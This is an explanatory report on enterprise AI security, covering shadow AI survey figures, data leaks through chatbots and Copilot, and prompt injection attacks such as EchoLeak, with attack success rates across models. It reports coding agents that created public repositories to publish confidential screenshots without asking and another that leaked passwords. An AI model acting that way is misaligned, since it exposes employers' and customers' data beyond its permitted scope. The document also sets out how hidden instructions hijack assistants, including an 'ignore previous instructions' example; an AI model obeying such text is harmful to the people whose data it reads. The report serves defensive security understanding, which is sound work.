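# Security risks of enterprise AI adoption, and the argument for tolerating early rollout mistakes

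## What organisations have adopted and who is using it

Enterprise AI adoption is the spread of artificial intelligence tools through the everyday work of companies and public bodies. Most of these tools are built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to respond appropriately to the text it receives. Employees use them to draft letters, look things up, summarise documents and write code, and some now hand over whole tasks. Security teams, which protect a company's data and systems, normally review new software before staff may use it. But reviews take time and anyone can sign up for a chatbot in a minute, so much AI use has begun without one. The risk this creates depends mainly on what each tool can read and do.

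### Four kinds of use

Suppose an employee has to answer a customer's complaint about a contract. The simplest option is to use a public chatbot on a personal account, such as the free version of ChatGPT. She pastes in the contract and asks for a reply. The chatbot can read what she types, pastes or uploads, any earlier conversations her account retains, and usually the public web. It returns text, which reaches the customer or the company's records only if she copies it there. Her employer has no agreement with the provider and cannot see or delete the conversation.

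A business chatbot that an employer has bought under contract may look identical to a consumer one, and it gives the same sort of reply to a pasted document. But the contract limits what the provider may do with the text, and commonly rules out training future models on it. The company's own administrators can also open and close accounts and, in many products, inspect a log.

With an assistant connected to company mail and files, she no longer pastes anything. She asks about the complaint, and the software searches the mailboxes, calendars and shared folders she has permission to open, picks out passages that look relevant and passes them to the model. The search also covers messages from outsiders and documents she has forgotten or never knew she could open. The assistant can draft the reply in her mail program, and some products can send it or edit a file once she agrees. Microsoft's Copilot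 is a familiar example. A March 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos and the research group Epoch AI found that 61% of Copilot users reach it within products like Word, Excel or Teams. A company can therefore acquire an assistant through an update to software it already has, with no new purchase to prompt a review. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) lists such built-in features among the three main ways in which unapproved AI weakens security at the Australian infrastructure operators it studied.

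An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line, email or a database. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes out an action, a surrounding program executes it, and the result goes back to the model as new text, repeating until the task ends. An agent given the complaint could look up the customer's payments, correct the invoice, issue a refund and send the email, perhaps without the employee approving each step. Each action runs with the employee's own permissions, so an agent used by a system administrator can read and change a great deal.

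Programmers adopted agents first, and other office staff are following. The Boston Consulting Group's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers. It found that the share of regular AI users reporting agents integrated into workflows rose from 13% to 30% in a year.

Brand names are a poor guide to which kind of tool an employee is using. A chatbot she uses through a private account can become a connected assistant once she clicks "allow" on a request for access to her work mailbox. It is still on her personal account, and her employer may not know about the change.

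### What security protects

Security specialists classify harm by which of three goals it undermines. One is confidentiality, which means that information reaches only the people who should have it. An employee who pastes a customer list into a public chatbot breaches confidentiality even if no one misuses the list.

Integrity means that information and systems stay accurate and change only when someone with authority changes them. A chatbot's summary that drops the word "not" from a contract clause damages integrity once it enters the file. Whether anybody catches the error depends on how closely people check. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, in which workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. Those outputs may simply have been good, but with so little editing, a wrong one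 can easily reach the file.

Availability means that people can use systems and data when they need them. For example, if an agent deletes a live database while cleaning up a server, customers cannot place orders until someone restores a backup.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues link unapproved AI mainly to the first two goals, along with the loss of records that auditors would need. That fits what they found in the field, where people were typing into public chatbots and there was no sign of agents. A chatbot that only returns text has far fewer direct ways to take a company's systems offline than an agent with an administrator's permissions.

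### From shadow IT to shadow AI

Employees were using unapproved software long before chatbots. This is part of shadow IT, which covers any hardware, software or service that employees use without formal approval from the IT department, such as a free online spreadsheet where a team keeps its client list. Canale and Soulis reviewed the research and attribute shadow IT mostly to good intentions. Business units need tools faster than the IT department can supply them, and cloud services have made those tools very easy to get. They also cite a review of 107 studies which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT there is.

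Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. As with other unapproved software, a company cannot apply its controls to a system it has not found. Shadow AI is harder to limit, partly because a chatbot needs no installation and often no payment, and partly because it is useful for almost any task involving text, so the temptation to use it isn't confined to one department.

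"Approval" is less clear-cut than the definition suggests. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed US adults by the news site Cybernews, which MarketingProfs reported, 59% said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved, yet 57% said their direct manager knew about such use and supported it. A department head can therefore know about a tool that is hidden from the security team.

### How many employees use AI

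The newest national figures for the United States come from the polling company Gallup, which surveys a random sample of employees every quarter. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put the same shares at 45%, 23% and 10% a year earlier, in a sample of 23,068, so regular use has grown faster than occasional use.

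Other national surveys found similar rates. In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, about 43% of respondents (469 of 1,103) had used AI at least partly for work in the previous seven days. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers adults aged 18 to 64, used generative AI on the job in May 2026, up from 40.7% the previous November. BCG found a far higher rate, with 74% of white-collar staff without managerial duties using AI at least several times a week. Its survey left out shops, kitchens and building sites, and it included countries such as India where adoption is well ahead of the American rate. BCG's figure is probably the closer guide for an office-based company.

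People mostly use AI for everyday tasks. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users used it for writing or editing, 49% for search and research, 16% for coding and 16% for automation.

Estimates of how much time AI saves vary widely. The Real-Time Population Survey's tracker puts the savings at 2.2% of all working hours, or just under an hour per forty-hour week averaged across all workers. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 31% of recent users saved one to two hours and a quarter saved less than one. Among regular users without managerial duties in BCG's survey, 42% report saving at least a full day a week. These figures are all workers' own estimates, but even the smaller ones help explain why people use AI without waiting for permission.

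Employers have been slower. In August 2026, 49% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI tools, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. Ipsos (2026) asked 373 people who used AI for work in March whether their employer paid for it or provided it. Half relied only on a personal subscription or free access, 33% used an employer's service and 11% used both. Some employers will have approved the use of personal accounts, so the survey does not show how many people were breaking a rule.

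### Unapproved use and concealment

The most recent figure on rule-breaking is a headline one from Hale (2026), whose *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* reported in October that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), a survey by the polling firm Wakefield Research for the software company PagerDuty, gives more detail. It found that 66% of those who have used AI for work had at some time used an AI tool there while believing that company policy forbade it. The 66% is not a share of all office staff, as the title suggests. The Logic (2026) reported a lower figure from the information company Thomson Reuters, and HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* and Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reported a still lower one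 from the computer maker Lenovo.

| Sponsor and source | Date | People surveyed | Unapproved use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, in The Logic | Published June 2026 | Professional workers, worldwide | More than a third use unsanctioned tools |
| PagerDuty | April 2026 | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of $500 million or more, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US | 66% of those who have used AI for work have ever used a forbidden tool |
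| Lenovo, in HCAMag and Help Net Security | December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time staff at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries | Between a fifth and a third use AI outside the IT department's oversight |
| Cybernews, in MarketingProfs | August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | 59% use tools their employer has not approved |

Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. Asking whether people have ever used an unapproved tool produces higher figures than asking whether they use one every week. In Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of UK employees had used an unapproved consumer tool at work and 51% did so weekly. "Forbidden" also covers fewer tools than "not approved", because many companies have never ruled on a tool. Several of the sponsors sell technology to the employers they are warning,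 most plainly Microsoft, which offers the approved alternative. Overall, it seems safe to say that between a fifth and a half of office staff use unapproved AI in an ordinary week or month, and that more have tried it. Interviews also suggest that use is widespread. Of the 27 Australian operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed between December 2025 and April 2026, 26 described shadow AI as common. The other reported none and credited early, comprehensive blocking.

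Hiding AI use is separate from breaking rules, and people do it for different reasons. In PagerDuty's survey, 38% had shared AI-assisted work without saying they had used AI, and 39% would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told no. When Wakefield asked AI users why they might conceal it, 33% cited scrutiny from managers, 30% restrictive policies or the judgement of colleagues, and 29% uncertainty about whether the rules allowed it. Another 29% said they would not hide it at all. Approving a tool addresses the worry about rules but not an employee's fear of looking lazy.

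Canale and Soulis cite two older surveys which show that none of this is new. In 2024 Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people and found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work. Of the AI users, 78% brought their own tools and 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. These figures and PagerDuty's 38% can't be read as a rise and fall in secrecy, because the samples differ and the 52% measures reluctance to admit using AI, the 61% avoiding the subject, and the 38% failing to mention it.

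### Three responses

Managers have not settled on how to respond to shadow AI. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for it, although 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved and only 21% recalled receiving a warning about AI policy. Among the same executives, 62% thought the risk of shadow AI was overstated compared with the risk of not using AI at all, so at least 40% must have held both views.

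People take three positions on the problem. Some argue that a company should block AI tools until someone has shown them to be safe, because nobody can retrieve data once it has left the company. Others argue that employees will use AI anyway, so the company should direct them to approved tools, limit what those tools can access and monitor them. A third group favours early adoption. They believe that an organisation learns to use AI safely only by using it, and that some mistakes are acceptable if they keep it from falling behind.

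## How company data leaves through AI tools

Data leakage means company information reaching people or systems that should not have it. Attackers can cause it by hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads, or by stealing the permissions that connect one online service to another. It also happens without an attacker, when employees paste company data into chatbots, assistants show it to the wrong colleagues, or agents publish it while doing what someone asked. Whether the company can get the data back depends mostly on who ends up with it.

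### Material that employees paste or upload

When an employee pastes a customer's contract into a free chatbot, the text travels over an encrypted connection to the provider, which runs the model on it. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but the provider receives the contract in readable form. It stores the conversation so that she can return to it, and usually keeps separate logs for tracing faults and detecting abuse. It holds this data under terms that she accepted but her employer may never have read.

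How long the copy lasts depends on the account and its settings. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has long kept consumers' chats until users delete them, then removed them from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing a copyright suit by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted, a duty that lasted until September. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its consumer terms to let it keep chats for up to five years if users allowed training on them. Its existing 30-day period still applied to users who refused.

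The provider's staff and contractors may also read the contract, since they review some consumer chats to investigate abuse or judge answer quality. In its privacy notice for the consumer version of its Gemini chatbot, Google has asked users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. The notice has also allowed Google to keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

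Consumer accounts with all three companies have also allowed training on users' chats unless the user turns a setting off. Training adjusts billions of numbers so that the model predicts text better. It doesn't save a copy of the contract, and most single passages leave no recoverable trace. Researchers have nonetheless got language models to reproduce training text word for word, most easily text that occurs many times in the training data. A contract that one person pasted once is therefore unlikely to turn up in a stranger's answer, but nobody can reliably remove it from a trained model.

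OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised not to train on business customers' content by default. Administrators of the larger plans can set how long chats are kept, and some customers who connect their own software to a model can arrange for the provider to store nothing after it answers. The 2025 court order exempted customers with these no-storage arrangements and ChatGPT's Enterprise plan. The provider still has to process the text, and on ordinary business terms it may keep some of it for a limited time to check for abuse. Terms change often and differ between plans with very similar names, so a company needs to read the current version for the exact product it is buying.

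A company can therefore, at best, take back only some of the data its employees share with an AI tool. The employer can often delete a conversation held on a business account, but only the employee can delete one held on a personal account, and she can't withdraw a copy a reviewer has already taken or undo past training.

In the best-known early case, the Korean press reported in March 2023 that Samsung's semiconductor division had three leaks within about three weeks of allowing ChatGPT. One engineer pasted in faulty source code from a measurement database and asked for a fix. Another submitted code for identifying defective equipment and asked for improvements. A third employee transcribed a recorded meeting and had ChatGPT write the minutes. All three were using ChatGPT for tasks it does well. OpenAI could train on the material by default, and it did not add a simple opt-out switch until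 late April. No one has shown that Samsung's code reached a competitor, but the company had lost control of the copies. It later banned such tools.

A more recent leak, in Australia, is much better documented. The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, a state agency that helps communities recover from disasters, runs a programme that offers to buy, rebuild or raise flood-prone homes. In March 2025 a contractor uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants to ChatGPT. The file had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it held personal information about 2,031 people, including addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. It contained no passport, tax, Medicare or driver's licence numbers.

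The NSW Reconstruction Authority's monitoring detected the file, but the agency took months to work out what was in it. According to Butcher (2026), *New details emerge on RA data breach*, officials told a parliamentary hearing that the contractor had downloaded the records from Salesforce, an online service for managing customer data, and uploaded them through a personal ChatGPT account. The agency therefore had to ask the contractor for the files, and it first received the wrong ones. Forensic specialists then had to sort through the records. The responsible minister was formally notified on 7 July, and residents heard in October. In its first public statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the agency could say only that up to 3,000 people might be affected. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* pointed out that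 the agency released the news on a public holiday.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority has found no evidence that a third party obtained the data, and it considers the risk of misuse low. But its public register entry, published on 26 March 2026, a year after the upload, still lists the period the information was available as "Ongoing". The agency has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its core systems. The download limits may do more good, because contractors can't paste 12,000 rows into any tool if they can't download them.

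The agency was also fortunate to have any record of the upload. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues observed no major incidents at the infrastructure operators they studied, but one interviewee pointed out that many people work from home or on site, where they may be using AI on personal devices. If someone retypes a paragraph into a chatbot on her own phone, her employer has no log of it. The lack of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

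### Files that an assistant brings to light

An approved assistant can leak data without sending it outside the company. Most large organisations have files with the wrong permissions. For example, someone shares a folder of salary reviews with the whole company to save a colleague from waiting for access, then forgets about it. This may do no harm for years, because nobody knows the folder is there. An ordinary keyword search finds it only if someone happens to type words that the files contain.

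Assistants commonly search documents by meaning. The software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts an employee's question in the same way and compares the result with the stored lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is close to 1 when the arrows point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. The question "Who is leaving in the spring?" can therefore bring up a file headed "Proposed headcount reductions, Q2", although the two share no important words.

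The assistant leaves out anything that the employee doesn't have permission to open. The file can still leak when this check works, because here the permission itself is wrong. The file was protected only by being hard to find, and search by meaning makes it easy to find. An employee who isn't snooping might ask for a summary of plans that affect her team and get the redundancy list in reply.

Many companies first experienced this with Microsoft's Copilot. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at its launch 42 months earlier "staggering", when the AI could search freely across SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files. Administrators now have more ways to limit it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites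 from Copilot. Someone still has to find and correct the bad permissions on those sites.

In this kind of leak, a colleague ends up with the information and perhaps a chat history and a document she has written from it. The company can't make her forget what she read, such as her manager's salary, but it is in a better position than the company whose contract went to a free chatbot. It can correct the permission, delete the copies and check its logs to see who else received the file. It also has authority over her.

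Companies can also mark individual files and emails with a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", but a label does not necessarily stop an AI assistant from using them. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) tells administrators to check what usage rights the label grants and whether a separate rule makes Copilot skip files that carry it. A company can label its documents correctly without having set up this rule.

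In early 2026 the rule failed, and Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential at companies that had set it to exclude them. Microsoft's service notice attributed this to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule after the repair, using a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content, which is how the rule should work. Its article makes the obvious criticism that Microsoft should have thought to test Sent Items, since confidential messages routinely end up there.

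It is still unclear how long the fault lasted. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* gives a timeline based on Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February and began deploying a patch within three hours. A week later it dated the problem to 21 January, which could be when the fault began or when customers first reported it. On 19 February it was still waiting for the fix to reach every affected system. The first alert had described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which gives little indication that a security rule had stopped working, and the press took two weeks to notice.

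Microsoft said in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. The emails were in the user's own folders, and the user had written them. If so, the direct harm was small, and much less serious than a salary file reaching the wrong person. But companies use such rules for more than keeping readers out. A summary can lose its source email's label and then be shared more widely than the email would have been. The Stack also asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations, and Microsoft did not answer. Customers had set the rule up correctly and could do little except wait for Microsoft to fix the fault.

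### Agents that publish what they are working on

The third route begins when a programmer asks a coding agent to change the look of a screen and attach before-and-after pictures so that colleagues can check the result. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, colleagues do this in a pull request, a page for discussing a proposed change. People attach a picture by dragging it into the page in a web browser. According to Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, the problem arose because the agents were using GitHub's command-line program, which could add text to a pull request but not an image.

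Some agents got round this by creating a public repository, a project folder that anyone on the internet can open. They put the screenshots there and linked to them from the company's private pull request. The programmer saw the pictures she had asked for and had no particular reason to wonder where they were stored.

On 29 September 2026, the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that developers at more than 300 organisations had posted more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public repositories. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, puts the exact number of firms at 343. Glow did not name them but says they include one of the world's largest technology companies and a leading AI developer.

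Some of the images were sensitive. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a repair to an internal billing screen published images of a utility company's billing records. Images from a financial services firm showed the console it uses to move money and a withdrawal screen for a named client. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small free program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent itself had found the program and started using it.

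The practice could also spread between agents. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions, and were applying it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features weeks or months from release. An agent with a saved skill repeats the mistake every time it uses the skill, whereas an employee might make it only once or twice.

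To see how the leak happens, Glow reproduced it in a laboratory. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a private repository containing a version of the game Minesweeper and asked it to change the colour of the header. In its written reasoning, the agent noted that GitHub cannot display images from a private repository in a pull request, because the part of GitHub that fetches them does so without logging in, and that the private repository was supposed to contain only the game's single file. It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo". The agent was right that the images had to be public for the reviewers to see them, but it did not treat that as a reason to stop and ask.

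This is good evidence of how the leak happens but much weaker evidence of how common it is, because Glow's figures do not include the number of agents that handled screenshots without publishing them. Glow also did the count itself, and it has something to sell. It markets itself as "The Endpoint AI Company" (an endpoint is a device such as an employee's laptop), and its website invites visitors to book a demonstration. Still, anyone can look at a public repository, so the central claim is easier to check than most vendors' statistics.

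Once an image is public, the company can't know who has a copy, and deleting the repository doesn't remove the copies that other people have downloaded. The company may not even find the repository, since in 93% of cases the images were in one that an employee had created under their own username. Glow advises companies to start their search with the people who contribute to their private code, including those who have since left. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the manufacturer's images were still online when Glow contacted the company.

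Whether a company can repair a leak also depends on the type of data. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file, so it read through the computer's settings and leaked working passwords. A company can change a password within minutes and make the leaked copy useless, provided that nobody has used it first. A leaked billing history has no equivalent fix, because the company cannot replace a customer's past records with new ones.

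### What data loss prevention misses

Many companies already own data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive information leaving the company and warns about it or blocks it. The software usually recognises this information by finding a pattern, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card, by comparing outgoing text with stored fingerprints of known documents, or by reading a file's sensitivity label. These methods work best when the information keeps its original form and leaves by a route the software watches, such as an email attachment or a file upload in a browser. The software ought to catch a spreadsheet of names and dates of birth, like the one in New South Wales.

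Leaks in chatbot conversations are harder for software to detect. Suppose a confidential board paper reads "The company will close its Leeds plant in June, with the loss of 400 jobs." A manager who has read it asks a public chatbot how to tell 400 people in the north of England that their site is shutting this summer. The question reveals the plan, but it contains no confidentiality label or card number and shares no long run of words with the board paper. To detect the leak, the software would have to match the two texts by meaning and identify the plan as confidential. Some newer products use language models to attempt this. They will sometimes be wrong, and if they keep interrupting harmless questions, employees will soon have a reason to use their personal phones instead.

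Labels can now follow information through some changes of form. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) asked Copilot to turn a highly confidential conversation about an invented company takeover into a Word report, and the report automatically received the same label. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have taken the highest label found in the material it used. Paraphrased information therefore remains labelled as long as it stays in a labelled Microsoft file. If an employee copies two sentences from the report into another company's chatbot, the label does not carry over.

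The rules for Copilot also have gaps. According to Bertram, citations, file titles and files that users upload with their questions can still leak when a blocking rule is in force. Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* that the rule would cover labelled files wherever Office programs can open them, including on a computer's own disk, but this helps only if someone has labelled the file. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported on 3 December that Microsoft plans a control to keep sensitive but unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, one of its Copilot tools, and expects to release it in January 2027.

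Agents cause a different problem, because their traffic looks much like ordinary work. An agent that publishes a screenshot runs a command on the programmer's laptop, using the programmer's login. The image goes over an encrypted connection to GitHub, where the programmer also sends legitimate code all day. Software that monitors email and browser uploads does not detect the command. A network filter that allows GitHub has to inspect the encrypted traffic, as well as its destination, to distinguish the company's repositories from the employee's personal ones. Even then, most scanners "read text, not pixels", in Glow's phrase, so a customer's name in a picture of a billing screen passes as an ordinary image. Software that extracts text from images could catch some of these, but only on routes where a company has installed it.

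For this reason Glow puts more weight on how companies set up the agents than on scanning what they send. Most coding agents have a setting that stops them from working unattended, and Glow wants security teams, rather than each programmer, to control it. If an agent has to ask before it creates a public repository, someone can refuse, but that person still has to read the request before approving it.

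## How connected assistants and agents give attackers new ways in

Attackers can also cause leaks deliberately, and each connection an employee gives an AI tool makes this easier. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to enter it or take data from it. A chatbot that answers only what an employee types adds little to the attack surface. If the employee connects it to her mailbox, anyone who knows her email address can put text in front of the model, and the chatbot's maker now holds credentials for her mailbox. If she also lets it run commands, a trick that would previously have produced only a bad answer can delete files or send money. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, concludes that every component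 of an agent widens the attack surface, including its tools, its memory and the outside data it reads.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary content

Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model may follow this line, which the recruiter never sees.

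David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the article in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who thought this was an old problem with a known fix. The old problem involved SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. Carelessly written websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed straight into an SQL command, so a visitor could type his own command and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as something to store or look up, even if it contains a command.

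Language models have no such separation. A model receives the company's instructions, the employee's question and her emails as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Developers label each part with its source and train models to give a user's request more authority than a web page. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model has to learn to follow them.

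In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models learn this. They labelled each of a set of web text passages in five different ways, for example as the user's words or as material fetched by a tool. They then trained a simple classifier to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they gave the model text written like a user's request but labelled as fetched material, the classifier mostly identified it as the user's words. The model was apparently judging who was speaking by how the text sounded, which an attacker can control.

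This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist known attacks mainly because they have seen similar ones in training, which would leave them vulnerable to new kinds.

### EchoLeak

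In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found they could extract a company's data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes the attack, which Aim called EchoLeak. The email looked innocent but contained instructions for Copilot. When Copilot went through the employee's mail for relevant material, it read and followed the instructions, collecting sensitive information from internal files. It also hid where the instructions had come from.

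The programmer Simon Willison had seen the same basic attack in a dozen other products. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) explains that the hidden instructions make the assistant put private data into a web address on the attacker's server, which receives the data when the address is opened. Willison calls the conditions for this theft the "lethal trifecta": the system can read private data, it takes in text from strangers, and it can send information out. An assistant connected to a work mailbox meets the first two conditions from the start, so much depends on how well its maker has restricted its ability to send information out.

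Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June 2025, describing the flaw as "AI command injection" in Copilot that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, partly because the database counted no effects beyond Copilot itself. Under both assessments, the attack was simple to carry out and needed no account and no action by the victim.

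The record lists no known exploitation, and Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But the fix took five months, during which customers were running a vulnerable product and could not have known. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and Aim held back its research until the work was complete. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

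Similar flaws have followed. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another command injection in Copilot that let an outsider obtain information, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reports another information leak, announced in May. Microsoft had fully dealt with the first before it told the public. A large supplier has an advantage over a small one because it can repair such faults for all its customers at once, but each repair blocks only the attack paths that somebody has found.

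### Whether there is a cure

David C doubts that developers will ever be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He advises companies to treat it as a residual risk, one that remains after controls are in place. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, it may be a poor use of a language model. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

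Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, compares the model to a worker at a drive-through restaurant. If a customer orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker refuses. She knows who normally asks for what, and she can check with her manager when something seems odd. Models lack most of these safeguards. Schneier and Raghavan argue that suppliers can block particular tricks but that general protection is impossible with today's models. They say they "honestly don't know" whether anyone can build a future model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel and is immune to prompt injection.

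In July, Schneier repeated that prevention is impossible in the general case. A reader objected that the research he linked to covered a different problem, users talking a chatbot out of its rules, and that a model with another design might keep instructions separate from data. Gruss also hopes for such a redesign. The objection seems fair, since no one has shown that every possible design must fail. But a company choosing tools now has only existing designs to choose from, and these all fail some of the time.

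### Defences in 2026

How often AI agents fail to resist hijacking has changed a great deal and varies widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

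By July, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 was doing better still. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, whose staff also led the competition study, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the comparison with rival models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, and between 20.0% and 43.9% of the time against the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company's exposure can therefore change twentyfold with its choice of model. Anthropic published these figures about its own product, though the test was Gray Swan's.

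A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can make many attempts at almost no cost. If a criminal emailed fifteen injections to each of 1,000 employees whose assistants run on the best model in that comparison, about 20 would work at the test's rate. The real number could be lower, because skilled people wrote the test's attacks and a company may have other defences, or higher if the attacker learns from failed attempts. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which human testers who kept adapting eventually broke nearly every model, including some with almost perfect scores on standard tests. That result is compatible with the competition's low rates, which measure the share of attempts that work and not whether a persistent attacker eventually gets in.

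Some of the protection comes from the product around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser, 31.5% of hijacking attempts succeeded without added safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the rate for its successor, Opus 5, was zero across 129 browser scenarios. A company that connects one of these models to its own tools can't assume that it gets the same safeguards.

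Cheaper and older models do much worse. *INFUSE* (2026), an October test that included small models such as GPT-4o-mini, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The models explicitly refused no more than 1% of the time. Attacks also hurt performance on the tasks the user had asked for, with GPT-4o-mini's score falling from 77.5% to 62.6%. Many unapproved tools don't show which model they use, so an employee may not know which of these rates applies to her.

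Training agents on more injection attacks can make them easier to hijack instead of safer, according to research that Zorz (2026) describes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes. Newer models have come out since the summer, and the security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from finding them, but one successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that a model is immune.

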